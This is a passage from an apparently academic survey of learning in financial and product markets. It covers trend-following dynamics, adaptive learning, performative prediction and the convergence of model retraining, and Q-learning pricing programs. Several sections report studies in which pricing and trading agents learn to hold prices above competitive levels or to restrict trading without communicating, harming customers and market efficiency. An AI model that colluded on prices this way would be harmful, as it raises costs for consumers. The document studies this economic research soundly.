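At the fundamental price, neither group makes money from trading, but fundamentalists still pay for their research. Trend followers' net profit is therefore higher by 1, and their share is 1/(1 + e^(−b)), which is 73 percent if b is 1, 88 percent if b is 2 and 95 percent if b is 3. The fundamental equilibrium is unstable when this share exceeds eleven-twelfths, which happens when b is above ln 11, or about 2.4. This market is therefore less stable when traders respond more sharply to profits, and are in that sense more rational.

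The gap between price and fundamental value does not grow forever, because the price of an overpriced share would have to keep rising to cover the interest on the money tied up in it. When the price does not rise fast enough, trend followers lose money, and fundamentalists, who bet on a fall, earn enough to cover their research. Traders switch to the fundamentalist rule and the price moves back. Near the fundamental value, research no longer earns back its cost, and traders drift back to the free trend-following rule.

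If b is just above 2.4, these forces balance at a constant price above or below the fundamental one. When b reaches about 3.3, the price starts to cycle around one of these levels. At higher values of b, the price moves chaotically. It keeps fluctuating without any shocks, and tiny differences in the starting point lead to quite different paths. With a little noise, the price also jumps between overvaluation and undervaluation.

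None of this happens if the trend followers expect the gap to grow at less than the interest rate, because the equilibrium is then stable at every intensity of choice. In the asset market with a fundamental price of 60, where interest is 5 percent, this means an expected growth factor below 1.05. If the factor is larger than the square of one plus the interest rate, the price may diverge without limit.

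Instability can arise without research costs. Hommes describes a version in which fundamentalists pay nothing and compete with optimists, who always expect a price above the fundamental value, and pessimists, who always expect one below it. The equilibrium again becomes unstable when traders respond strongly enough to profits. In the limit of an infinitely strong response, the price repeats a four-period cycle, and all three groups earn the same on average. This contradicts the economist Milton Friedman's argument that informed traders would drive irrational speculators out of the market by taking their money.

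Adding trend following to the optimists' and pessimists' rules makes the cycles irregular. Returns then have almost no correlation with past returns, as in real markets, and a little noise makes them very hard to forecast. *Bifurcation Routes to Volatility Clustering under Evolutionary Learning* (Gaunersdorfer, Hommes and Wagener, 2008) uses switching between fundamentalists and trend followers to explain why calm and turbulent periods in financial markets both tend to last. A firm that regularly switches to whichever forecasting model earned most in the latest period is following the Brock-Hommes rule with a high intensity of choice.

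### When learning barely matters

Learning does not always have such large effects. Carceles-Poveda and Giannitsarou (2007), in *Asset Pricing with Adaptive Learning*, put least-squares and constant-gain learners into two standard models of a whole economy. In one, dividends are determined outside the model, as in the model of Adam and colleagues. In the other, firms produce goods, invest in capital and pay out what is left as dividends.

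Least-squares learning barely changed asset prices in either model because the learners were soon close to rational expectations. Least squares converges very slowly in markets with slopes near one, but the learners in those markets had to find the average price. The agents here already know it and learn only how prices move around it.

In the economy without production, constant-gain learning made share prices more volatile and moderately raised the equity premium. The price-dividend ratio predicted future returns about as well as it does in the data. Most of the improvements were still too small to explain real markets. The effects were weaker with production, because the gradual build-up of capital smooths share prices. The results also depended on the agents' initial beliefs and on the gain, and learners with longer memories behaved more like rational agents.

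Carceles-Poveda and Giannitsarou regard their findings as a lower bound on what learning can explain, because their agents know the steady state and do not learn about growth. The model of Adam and colleagues supports that reading, since its investors produce large swings by learning about price growth. The difference also means that knowing investors learn from past prices is not enough to predict a boom. In *Complex Dynamics in Equilibrium Asset Pricing Models with Boundedly Rational, Heterogeneous Agents*, Beaumount, Guan and Kercheval found that even a single model with constant-gain learners could either converge to equilibrium or produce chaotic prices and trading volumes, depending on its parameters.

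*Learning from Experience in the Stock Market* (Nakov and Nuño, 2012) gives one explanation for why a whole population would keep a constant gain. Its investors learn only from what has happened in their own lifetimes. Each grows more certain with age, but older investors die and younger ones with short memories replace them, so the population as a whole never stops learning. The share price fluctuates around the rational expectations equilibrium instead of settling there.

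### Changing risk premia and what investors say they expect

Many financial economists explain the same swings without assuming mistaken beliefs. A share is worth its future dividends discounted at the return that investors require, and that return may change. If a share pays 1 per quarter forever and the required return falls from 2 to 1.5 percent a quarter, the share's price rises from 50 to 67. This 33 percent rise is as large as the one in the first quarter of the learning example, but here investors' beliefs are correct.

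Investors demand an extra return, called the risk premium, for holding risky assets. In John Campbell and John Cochrane's influential 1999 model, people grow used to a standard of living. When a recession pushes their spending down towards that standard, they become very reluctant to take risks and demand a high premium, so share prices fall. In good times they accept a low premium and prices rise. With very high risk aversion, the learning model of Adam and colleagues matches individual statistics about as well as Campbell and Cochrane's model.

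The two explanations are hard to tell apart from price data alone, since both imply that high prices come before low returns. They also overlap in the Branch-Evans model, where a boom starts because investors require a smaller premium, though they do so because they have underestimated the risk.

The explanations differ on what investors expect when prices are high. If a low risk premium caused the boom, investors should expect low future returns, whereas if learning caused it, they should expect high ones. In *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (2014), Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer examined six sources of survey data on investors' expectations. Investors expected high returns after the market had risen and when share prices were high, while the standard forecasting models predicted low ones. The learners in the Adam model behave the same way, and the finding is hard to reconcile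 with investors knowingly accepting a low premium.

Professional investors may think differently. In *Equity Return Expectations and Portfolios* (2024), Magnus Dahlquist and Markus Ibert found from the published return forecasts of large asset managers that these managers expected a higher premium on shares when prices were low than when they were high. The surveys therefore fit a market that contains both kinds of investor. Each group's effect on the price depends on how much money it moves when its expectations change, which surveys of expected returns do not measure.

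## When does retraining on a market the model has changed converge?

Most of the learners described so far revise their beliefs a little after each price. A firm that periodically retrains a machine-learning model makes larger updates. Trades based on the old version helped set the prices that the new version learns from, so each retraining can change the market again.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of this loop for computer science in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that rates a borrower as risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

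### Stable models and optimal models

In this theory, the data depend on which model is in use. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use generates, so refitting it on those data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the smallest error when each model is judged on the data that its own use would generate.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable forecast can differ from the one with the smallest expected squared error. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time when the forecast is 50 percent, and each point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. The stable forecast is 62.5 percent, because it makes the true chance 62.5 percent. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 66.7 percent, which makes the true chance 63.3 percent and so overstates it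 by more than three points. Its expected error is still slightly smaller because it moves the true chance further from 50 percent, which makes the coin easier to predict.

A firm big enough to move prices could gain in the same way by steering the market towards outcomes it can forecast. Retraining does not optimize for such gains, because each refit treats its data as fixed. This gain is not available in the two example markets, because the noise has the same size whatever traders forecast. A forecast of 60 is therefore both stable and optimal in those markets.

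### The condition for convergence

Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity is how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The distance is the average amount by which one would have to shift the observations to turn one dataset into the other.
- Smoothness is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss, the function that scores errors, can change as the model or the data change.
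- Curvature is the slowest rate at which that slope changes as the model moves. A loss with high curvature has a sharp minimum.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

sensitivity × smoothness ÷ curvature < 1

If two models differ by one unit, their data differ by at most the sensitivity, which changes the slope of the loss by at most sensitivity × smoothness. The best fit then moves by at most that change divided by the curvature, so the two refitted models differ by at most the ratio above. If the ratio is below one, each refit shrinks the distance to the stable model by at least a fixed proportion.

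The theorem has a forerunner in economics. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the retraining theorem as an algorithmic counterpart of that result.

Now apply the condition to a model that forecasts one price and minimises the squared error. The slope of (forecast − price)² is 2 × (forecast − price), which changes by 2 for each unit of either, so smoothness and curvature are both 2 and cancel out. Raising the forecast by one unit shifts every possible price by α, so the sensitivity is |α|, the size of the feedback slope. The condition becomes

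|α| < 1

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that, for squared error, retraining converges if and only if the slope is between −1 and 1, because each refit multiplies the gap between the model and the stable point by the slope.

E-stability requires only that α be below one. Retraining has a stricter condition because a model fitted to the newest batch of prices forecasts the average of that batch, which is the price its predecessor's forecast produced. In the earlier notation, the belief moves all the way from a to T(a), which is learning with a gain of one. The general condition also measures how far the data move but not in which direction, so it does not account for how negative feedback helps a learner that takes small steps.

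Both example markets pass. The gap to 60 halves in about 14 rounds, as it does with forecasters who repeat the last price. For a firm that retrains every quarter, that is three and a half years. In the asset market, this is still far faster than fitting all past prices.

### A slope of −2

In a crop market with a steeper slope, old data are what makes learning work. Suppose that

price = 180 − 2 × average forecast + noise

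The equilibrium is 60 and is E-stable. All traders use the same model, which starts one unit too high, and each refit follows a batch of prices large enough for the noise to average out. The table compares a model fitted only to the newest batch with one fitted to all batches so far.

| Refits | Forecast, newest batch only | Forecast, all batches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61 | 61 |
| 1 | 58 | 58 |
| 2 | 64 | 61 |
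| 3 | 52 | 60 |
| 4 | 76 | 60 |
| 5 | 28 | 60 |
| 6 | 124 | 60 |

The left-hand model's error doubles with every refit, and the next batch would have a negative average price. The right-hand model overshoots at the first two refits, when it has only one or two batches to learn from, and reaches the equilibrium at the third. An engineer who saw the left-hand model's errors growing might retrain it more often on fresher data, but that would only make the swings come faster.

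*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining that also uses data from earlier versions of the model converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the newest data alone, and can converge faster.

Another remedy is a penalty on large forecasts, which machine-learning engineers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. Hardt shows that with a penalty of size δ, retraining converges if and only if |α| is below 1 + δ. The penalty also moves the resting point. With a slope of −2 and a penalty of 2, the model in this crop market settles at a forecast of 36, and the price is then 108. Hardt also shows that the owner can calculate the slope from two successive refits, and an owner who knows the slope can work back from 36 to the original resting point of 60.

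### What can go wrong when an assumption fails

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if the sensitivity is too high or the loss lacks smoothness or curvature. In one of their examples, where the loss has no curvature, the model jumps between 1 and −1 forever, no matter how weakly the data respond to it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that convergence is not guaranteed if any one of the assumptions fails. Retraining may still converge in a particular market.

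Sudden reactions to forecasts are a more practical problem. Perdomo and colleagues imagine an outcome that is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. If the model is repeatedly refitted to the newest outcome, its forecast alternates between 0 and 1, and no stable model exists. Similar jumps occur in markets when traders buy or sell once a forecast crosses a fixed level.

Real refits also use limited data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that such models can still reach a small neighbourhood of the stable point, but their proof allows only half as much sensitivity as with unlimited data. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study the related task of giving a range that contains the outcome with a stated probability once retraining has settled. The data needed grow with 1/(1 − L)², where L is the sensitivity. A sensitivity of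 0.5 requires 4 times as much data as a market that does not respond to the model, and 0.9 requires 100 times as much. At a sensitivity of one or more, no procedure can guarantee a useful range in every market. L measures changes in probabilities, so it is not the slope α, but here too the difficulty rises steeply as the feedback approaches a threshold of one.

### Stability without the condition

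In November 2026, Farina and Perdomo, in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, proved a form of stability that holds however strongly or suddenly the data respond to the model. Their result requires a no-regret algorithm, one whose regret per round shrinks to zero whatever data it receives. Regret is the algorithm's total error minus the total error of the best single fixed model, chosen in hindsight and scored on the same data.

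Over time, a model fitted to all past data does about as well on average as the best fixed model in hindsight, provided the loss has enough curvature. So does gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps. Refitting on only the newest batch can do worse. In the crop market with a slope of −2, if the owner keeps forecasts between 40 and 80, the refitted forecast ends up alternating between 40 and 80 while prices alternate between 100 and 20. It misses by 60 every time, while a constant forecast of 60 would have missed the same prices by 40.

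Farina and Perdomo show that the models a no-regret algorithm produces are stable as a mixture. If a forecaster picks one of them at random for each forecast, no single fixed model would beat the mixture's average error on the resulting data by more than a margin that shrinks as the algorithm runs longer.

This guarantee is weaker than the stability of one model, because the current model and the prices may both keep changing. In the example with the threshold at one half, a model fitted to all past outcomes is within 0.005 of one half after about 100 outcomes, but the outcomes keep alternating between 0 and 1. The guarantee also compares models on data that have already occurred, so it does not show which prices another model would have produced. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work with extreme cases in which a stable model has the largest possible error on its own data.

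The theorem also assumes that losses are bounded, which for squared error means keeping forecasts and prices within limits. This is why it is consistent with the earlier result that learners never converge when the slope is above one. Take a market with an equilibrium of 60 and a slope of 1.4, where traders forecast the average of all past prices and may not forecast above 100. If they start from 70 and there is no noise, their forecasts reach the limit after about 24 prices. The price is then 116, so their forecasts are 16 too low every period. No permitted forecast would do better, so the theorem's guarantee holds.

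When the ratio of sensitivity × smoothness to curvature exceeds one, methods other than retraining may not find a single stable model efficiently either. Farina and Perdomo report a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that this task then belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

### Several firms that retrain

A market usually contains many models, and each owner sees only a small part of the feedback. Suppose ten firms' forecasts each move the price with a slope of −0.2. A firm that tests how the price responds to its own model finds a sensitivity of 0.2, far below one. But the slopes add up to −2, so if all ten firms refit to the newest prices at the same time, their shared error doubles each round. If they take turns, the error shrinks to zero, because each firm refits while the other nine forecasts stay fixed.

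Farina and Perdomo summarise a condition that Narang and colleagues published in 2023 for convergence when several players retrain. The condition combines the ratios of all the players. For equal firms forecasting one price, it requires the total slope to be between −1 and 1. In general, the condition becomes harder to meet as the number of players grows.

Farina and Perdomo's result extends to several players without any such condition. If every player runs a no-regret algorithm on the data it observes, the record of all their models together, treated as a mixture, is stable, meaning that no player could have lowered its average error on the data that occurred by using one fixed model throughout.

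The grain market described earlier shows how much movement this permits. Its merchants learned twice as fast as its farmers, and both groups' forecasts swung more and more widely around 60. If the forecasts are kept within a fixed range, such as 0 to 120, both learning rules are no-regret algorithms and the guarantee applies to them, but the swings never stop. No fixed forecast would have served either group better, because the price itself was swinging.

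### Dealers who keep re-optimising

Market makers, dealers who continuously offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, face the same loop when they revise their strategies. *Performative Market Making* (Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre, 2025) assumes that the market price drifts towards the value around which the dominant dealers centre their quotes.

Suppose the price drifts toward the centre of the dealers' quotes at a rate of 1 per day. At the open, the dealers believe the price will rise by 0.5 by the close, so they centre their quotes 0.5 above the price and lower this premium steadily over the day. Their quotes push the price up, but only by 0.25. A dealer who understands this centres the quotes 0.25 above the price at the open and profits from the others. Once all dealers copy the new strategy, the price rises by only 0.08, so the new strategy is also out of date.

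Kleitsikas and colleagues conclude that repeated re-optimisation need not converge, because each new strategy replaces the price process it was designed for. Their simplest example does converge. At a drift speed of 1, the premium shrinks with every revision. At a speed of 5, it rises from 0.5 to 1.25, 2.08 and 2.60 before it starts to fall, and it does not drop back below 0.5 until the ninth revision. The premium eventually vanishes because the dealers' horizon ends at the close, which leaves less and less time for the drift to act. If dealers instead always looked a full day ahead, each revision would multiply the premium by the drift speed, and at a speed of 5 it would grow without limit.

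The stable strategy in this example is to centre quotes on the current price without predicting its direction. If dealers also worry about the shares they hold, those with too many lower their quotes to sell them, which pushes the price down and gives them a reason to lower their quotes further. When the drift speed times the time left equals one, the stable strategy lowers quotes by about 72 percent more than the standard formula, which ignores this effect. The calculation assumes that a dealer's expected holding stays constant over the day.

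### Twelve rounds of retraining in a simulated market

*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) tested retraining in a market where some investors trade on neural-network forecasts. The asset pays one dividend in the next period and then expires. All investors see a public record of past prices, past dividends and eight economic indicators, and each also has a private clue about the dividend. Fifty-five percent of investors read the last 16 periods of the record with a recurrent neural network, which goes through the data in order and keeps a running summary. The network has either 4 or 32 hidden units. The other 45 percent have no network and forecast from their private clue and the current price.

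In each round, Shimao froze all the models, let them trade to generate about a million observations, refitted every model to that data, and deployed the new versions together. Shimao ran twelve rounds from each of three starting points, in which none, half or all of the first group used the larger network. The main measure was how precisely the price reveals investors' private clues, which random trading partly hides.

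A market counted as settled if this precision, and each type of model's response to private clues, changed by less than 0.5 percent in each of the last three rounds. None of the nine markets settled when every round had fresh random shocks. Shimao then repeated the experiment with half of the first group using the larger network, and reused the same shocks in every round while letting prices respond to the new models. All three markets settled. No market in either experiment showed a clear two-round cycle.

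The drift was hard to see in the price, whose precision changed by only about 0.4 percent on average between the sixth and twelfth rounds. But in the last three rounds with fresh data, each refit changed the positions of investors with neural networks by 4 to 5 percent of their typical size. With reused shocks, the changes were below half a percent. Much of the movement therefore came from random differences between samples, as with a constant-gain learner, whose beliefs keep fluctuating.

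Sampling luck may not be the whole explanation. Shimao refitted the twelfth-round models four more times, each time on a separate new sample from the same market. The response of the group without networks fell further for all three starting points, so it was probably still moving in a definite direction. With only three starting points and twelve rounds, the experiment cannot show where the market would have ended up.

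In a simpler version with normally distributed data, Shimao calculates the equilibrium exactly. Near the equilibrium, each round of retraining multiplies errors by about 0.7, so they halve in roughly two rounds. This factor plays the same role as |α| in the one-price market. Shimao also checks a separate condition, that prices settle while the models stay frozen. A model that puts too much weight on yesterday's price can destabilise a market even if nobody retrains the model.

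The feedback in both versions is weaker than in a market for ordinary shares, where expected resale prices produce a slope close to one. Here investors never resell the asset, and they forecast a dividend that their trades cannot change. Retraining changes only what they learn from each other through the price.

Even so, the upgrade changed the behaviour of people who had bought nothing new. Starting from models that had been through twelve rounds with the small network, Shimao gave the larger network to the whole first group and then ran six more rounds, letting different groups retrain. The table shows how the upgrade affected precision, after subtracting the changes that retraining alone would have caused.

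| Source of the change | Change in precision |
|---|---|
| The upgrade itself, with no retraining | −6.75% |
| Retraining by the group that upgraded | +0.63% |
| Retraining by the group that did not upgrade | −3.00% |
| Interaction between the two groups' retraining | +0.65% |
| Total | −8.47% |

The upgrade had the largest effect, because investors who extract more from public data rely less on their private clues. All of the further loss came from the group that did not upgrade. Once these investors refitted their models to the new prices, they too gave their private clues less weight. This outweighed the effect of the larger positions they took because their forecasts seemed safer. The exact version has the same pattern. The upgrade lowers precision from 2.47 to 2.26. Retraining only the upgraded group then barely changes it (2.27), but retraining only the other group lowers it to 1.99.

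## Where do pricing and trading agents trained by reinforcement end up?

Retraining a model improves its forecasts, and its owner then decides how to trade on them. A reinforcement learner chooses prices or orders directly, so what it learns depends on which actions it tried and what its rivals were doing at the time. The artificial household described earlier had no rivals, but when several reinforcement learners share a market, their prices may settle above the competitive level, settle at it, or never settle. The outcome depends heavily on how their owners run the training.

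### Q-learning

Most of this research uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can recognise, called a state, and a column for each action. Each cell holds a Q-value, an estimate of the total profit from taking that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. After every action, the program updates the cell it has just used:

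new Q = (1 − γ) × old Q + γ × (profit + δ × best Q in the next state)

Here γ is the gain, or learning rate, and δ is the discount factor, the weight on next period's profit relative to this period's. Suppose γ is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the cell holds 6.00. The program earns 0.32, and the best cell in the next state holds 6.40. The bracket is then 0.32 + 0.95 × 6.40 = 6.40, and the cell rises to 6.06.

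Each update changes only one cell, so the program learns nothing about a price it does not try. It therefore has to explore by sometimes choosing an action that looks worse. Under the common ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy) rule, it picks at random with probability ε and takes the best-looking action the rest of the time. Exploration reduces profit, and each program's random prices also make the market harder for the others to learn. An owner can keep ε constant or gradually reduce it towards zero.

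A single Q-learner is guaranteed to find the best policy in an unchanging environment if it explores enough and its exploration fades. This guarantee does not hold when several learners share a market, because they keep changing one another's environment.

### Two pricing programs in a simulated market

The current debate began with Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), who let two Q-learning programs sell similar products to simulated customers in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Each unit costs 1 to make. If each firm chose its best price given the other's, both would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 per period. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 on each. The programs choose from 15 prices, from just below 1.47 to just above 1.92. They remember only the previous period's two prices, so each program's Q-table has 225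 states and 3,375 cells.

The programs started by choosing prices entirely at random and did so less often over time. In a typical setting, they still chose at random 37 percent of the time after 100,000 periods, but almost never after 850,000. A session ended when neither program had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 periods, which took about 850,000 periods on average in this setting. At one price change a minute, that is more than a year and a half.

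Calvano and colleagues repeated this for 10,000 combinations of gain and exploration speed, with 1,000 sessions each. On a scale where competitive profits score 0 percent and monopoly profits score 100 percent, the programs averaged between 70 and 90 percent across the combinations. A score of 85 percent corresponds to both firms charging about 1.77. In the setting they examined most closely, 64 percent of sessions ended with constant prices, and the rest ended in repeating cycles, usually between two sets of prices. Scores with three or four firms were lower but still substantial.

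If two firms both charge 1.77, one can briefly raise its profit from 0.32 to 0.35 by cutting its price to 1.60. But if both then charge the competitive price for just one period, each earns 0.22 instead of 0.32, a loss about three times the gain. The programs learned to punish a price cut with a limited period of low prices, then gradually return to high ones. They did so without communicating or being instructed to collude.

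Economists use the word collusion only for such schemes of reward and punishment, so Calvano and colleagues checked whether high prices disappeared when punishment could not work. At a discount factor of 0.35, the loss from a period of punishment barely outweighs the gain from undercutting, and the score fell to 16 percent. Programs with no memory, which cannot respond to a rival's price cut, priced only slightly above the competitive level.

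### Locking in a price when exploration fades

High prices can also survive without any punishment. Suppose that two shops can each charge a high or a low price, with these profits per period:

| A shop's own price | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 0 |
| Low | 10 | 1 |

Each shop earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does, but both earn more if both charge the high price than if both charge the low one. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

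Now suppose that every Q-value starts at zero and both shops happen to charge the high price in every period of exploration. The high price then has a positive Q-value, while the low price still has a Q-value of zero because neither shop has tried it. When exploration ends, both shops charge the high price forever, and neither learns that it could earn 10 by undercutting the other.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that this can happen with any number of firms and any list of prices. Their programs explore by softmax, which makes them more likely to choose prices that look better. The proof works for any price that earns a positive profit, so the shops could also lock in the low price and go on earning 1. Which price they keep depends on what they happened to try. The paper's minimum probability for lock-in counts only the path on which every firm charges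 the same price throughout, so it shows that lock-in is possible but not how common it is.

Some Q-tables do lead to punishment. One produces a grim trigger strategy, which charges the high price until somebody undercuts and the low price from then on. This strategy is an equilibrium if firms care enough about future profits. Always charging the high price is not an equilibrium, because a rival could undercut without being punished.

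### Programs without memory that keep exploring

If two competing pricing programs never stop exploring, both eventually learn that undercutting is profitable. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, study this case for programs that remember no past prices, in markets where the cheapest seller wins all the customers. Without exploration, any price that both firms charge can last forever. With constant exploration at a low rate, the programs charge the competitive price almost all the time in the long run. If they settle anywhere else, one experiment with a different price is enough to start a move to a resting point nearer the competitive price, but no single experiment can dislodge them from the competitive price itself.

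The two shops show why this may take very long. With a discount factor of 0.95, charging the high price forever is worth 8/0.05 = 160. If shop A tries the low price while shop B charges the high one, A earns 10, and its Q-value for the low price moves towards 10 + 0.95 × 160 = 162. Once that Q-value passes 160, A undercuts regularly. B loses its customers and eventually cuts its price too. Both now earn only 1, so the Q-values of the low price fall until the high price looks better again. The shops return to it, and the undercutting starts over.

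Each round lowers some of the inflated Q-values, which brings the market closer to staying at the competitive price, but exploration inflates them again. If a shop tries a very low price and earns 1, the formula values that price at about 1 + 152 = 153, although charging it forever would be worth only 20. This happens because the formula counts future profits as if the shop will return to its best price immediately afterwards.

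Xu and Zhao show that the Q-values move much like a random walk. When both programs explore at random, the walk almost always drifts away from the competitive outcome, so the expected wait to reach it is very long and grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises. At high discount factors, raising the gain first shortens the wait, then lengthens it, and then shortens it again. The market reaches the competitive price in a manageable time if at least one program avoids exploring unprofitable prices, but an ordinary pair of programs may take far longer than the life of the product they sell.

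### Programs with memory that never settle

An owner who expects the market to change has reason to keep a pricing program's gain and exploration rate constant, much as a constant-gain forecaster does. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) studies such programs in the prisoner's dilemma, with a memory of one period. Each program can face four states, one for each combination of the two programs' last prices, and chooses a high or low price in each. That gives 16 strategies and 256 pairs of strategies.

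These programs keep moving between pairs of strategies. Meylahn and Schäfer prove that if the gain is small enough, the programs return again and again to every pair in which each strategy is the best reply to some strategy. They don't settle on one price, so Meylahn and Schäfer ask what share of the time the programs cooperate. That share also matters to customers, because the harm from a high price depends on how long it lasts.

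The share depends mainly on two equilibria. In one, both shops always charge the low price. In the other, both play win-stay, lose-shift, charging the high price if they charged the same price as each other last time and the low price otherwise. After a price cut, both shops charge the low price for one period and then return to the high price.

Random exploration upsets an equilibrium when it makes the rejected price look better than the chosen one, so an equilibrium is more robust if the gap between their Q-values is wide. In the example, a shop that cheats on win-stay, lose-shift earns 10 and then 1, where it could have earned 8 and then 8. The gap, with next period's profit discounted, is

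(8 + 8δ) − (10 + δ) = 7δ − 2

In the equilibrium with low prices, a shop that tries the high price earns 0 instead of 1, so the gap is 1. The cooperative equilibrium is therefore more robust if 7δ − 2 > 1, or δ > 3/7 (about 0.43).

This calculation ignores the effect of exploration on profits. Meylahn and Schäfer include it and find that cooperation should dominate if

δ > 2(T + P − R − S) ÷ {(1 − ε) × [2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S)]}

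T is the profit from undercutting (10 in the example), R is the profit when both prices are high (8), P is the profit when both are low (1), and S is the profit of the shop that is undercut (0). The table shows the discount factor that cooperation requires as R varies and the other profits stay fixed.

| Profit when both charge high | Almost no exploration | 10% exploration | 20% exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
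| 9 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.85 | Impossible |

More exploration makes cooperation harder because each random price cut sets off a period of low prices.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of profits, gain, exploration rate and discount factor, with ten runs of 200 million periods for each. It predicted whether cooperation or low prices would dominate with a macro F1 score of 0.85 to 0.95. This score averages how well the formula predicts each outcome, counting both false alarms and missed cases. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always predicts the same outcome scores at most 0.5. The formula fits worse at high discount factors, where the true boundary between the two outcomes curves away from the formula's straight line.

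The tests cover only gains and exploration rates of at least 10 percent, and discount factors up to 0.85. At lower gains and exploration rates, many runs that began with different tables still divided their time differently after 200 million periods, which is about 380 years at one price a minute. The gain does not appear in the formula, but it strongly affects how long the programs take to reach the predicted shares. A program that has a small gain and explores little may in practice stay wherever its training left it.

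### Is the collusion an artefact of training?

Sceptics argue that high prices in these simulations come from the training schedule. Meylahn and Schäfer credit Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin with identifying fading exploration as a main cause and arguing that the apparent punishments may be by-products of learning. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak had already found that Q-learners kept prices high by restricting output, and restricted it even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future. Such programs cannot be colluding in the economist's sense, so they had probably failed to learn.

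Calvano and colleagues reply that their programs priced close to the competitive level when collusion could not be rational. In the setting they examined most closely, both programs ended up playing a best response to each other in about half of the sessions. On average, they lost only 0.2 percent of the achievable profit by not responding perfectly, so even a very clever rival would have found little to exploit. Meylahn and Schäfer go further, with programs that cooperate most of the time under suitable profits and discount factors even though exploration never fades.

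The sceptics' case is strongest for programs without memory. Xu and Zhao find that the high prices these programs reach are temporary, even if they last a long time. They also find that the high prices disappear, even without exploration, if the programs update their estimates for every price in every period, using what each price would have earned. Programs that can see and remember rivals' prices do have a way to keep prices high.

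Calvano and colleagues add that firms would soon drop a program that grossly failed to optimise. This is less convincing for locked-in prices. Two shops that never discover undercutting earn 8 each instead of 1, so their owners would see no sign of a fault in the accounts. Only testing a lower price would show whether the programs had failed to learn undercutting or were avoiding it because a rival would punish it. The shop that cut its price would start earning 10 in the first case, but would soon be worse off in the second.

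### Petrol stations in Germany

Evidence from real markets is scarce because firms rarely disclose their pricing software. German petrol stations, however, must report every price change to a public database in real time. Pricing software that learns from data became widely available to them in 2017, and Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the database to estimate the software's effect.

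The researchers could not see which stations had bought the pricing software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, a method two of them describe in Clark and Ershov (2023). They tracked how often each station changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if its sharpest breaks in at least two of these four measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

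Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that affect profits. To allow for this, the team predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters often help pay for new technology.

On this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15 percent. Stations without local competitors saw no increase, which is hard to explain if the software only helps to predict demand. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, in which case they rose by almost 40 percent. Where all had adopted, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. An immediate response removes most of the profit from undercutting.

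An earlier draft of the same study (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing programs, which is consistent with programs that need time to learn. The draft used three measures to identify adopters and counted about 30 percent of stations. It estimated an average rise in margins of 9 percent, so the average depends a good deal on which stations count as adopters. For markets with two stations that both adopted, the estimate was 38 percent, close to the later figure.

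The study cannot show what the software does, because a simple fixed rule that matches every price cut would produce the same pattern without any learning. Rival stations may also have bought the same program, and its supplier could then coordinate prices using data from all its customers. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms. The study is stronger evidence that competition weakens when every station in a market uses such software than that the programs learned to collude.

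### Speculators that trade too little

Traders with private information also earn more if they jointly limit their trading. Suppose a share costs 60, two speculators learn that it is worth 69, and each share they buy raises the price by 1. If each picks the best order given the other's, both buy 3 shares, the price rises to 66 and each earns 9. If they acted as a cartel, each would buy 2.25 shares and earn 10.1. The price would rise only to 64.5, so it would reflect half of the news instead of two-thirds.

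Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether Q-learning speculators learn to collude. Their simulated market also contains noise traders, whose orders are random, a market maker, and long-term investors who do not react to information. The speculators earned profits above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating.

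Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026), a paper for a European Central Bank conference, explains that trading programs learned to hold back when random trading was either light or heavy, but not in between. When it is light, the price reveals whether somebody has traded too aggressively. The programs then learn restraint because a price beyond a certain threshold leads the others to trade aggressively as well, which lowers everybody's profit.

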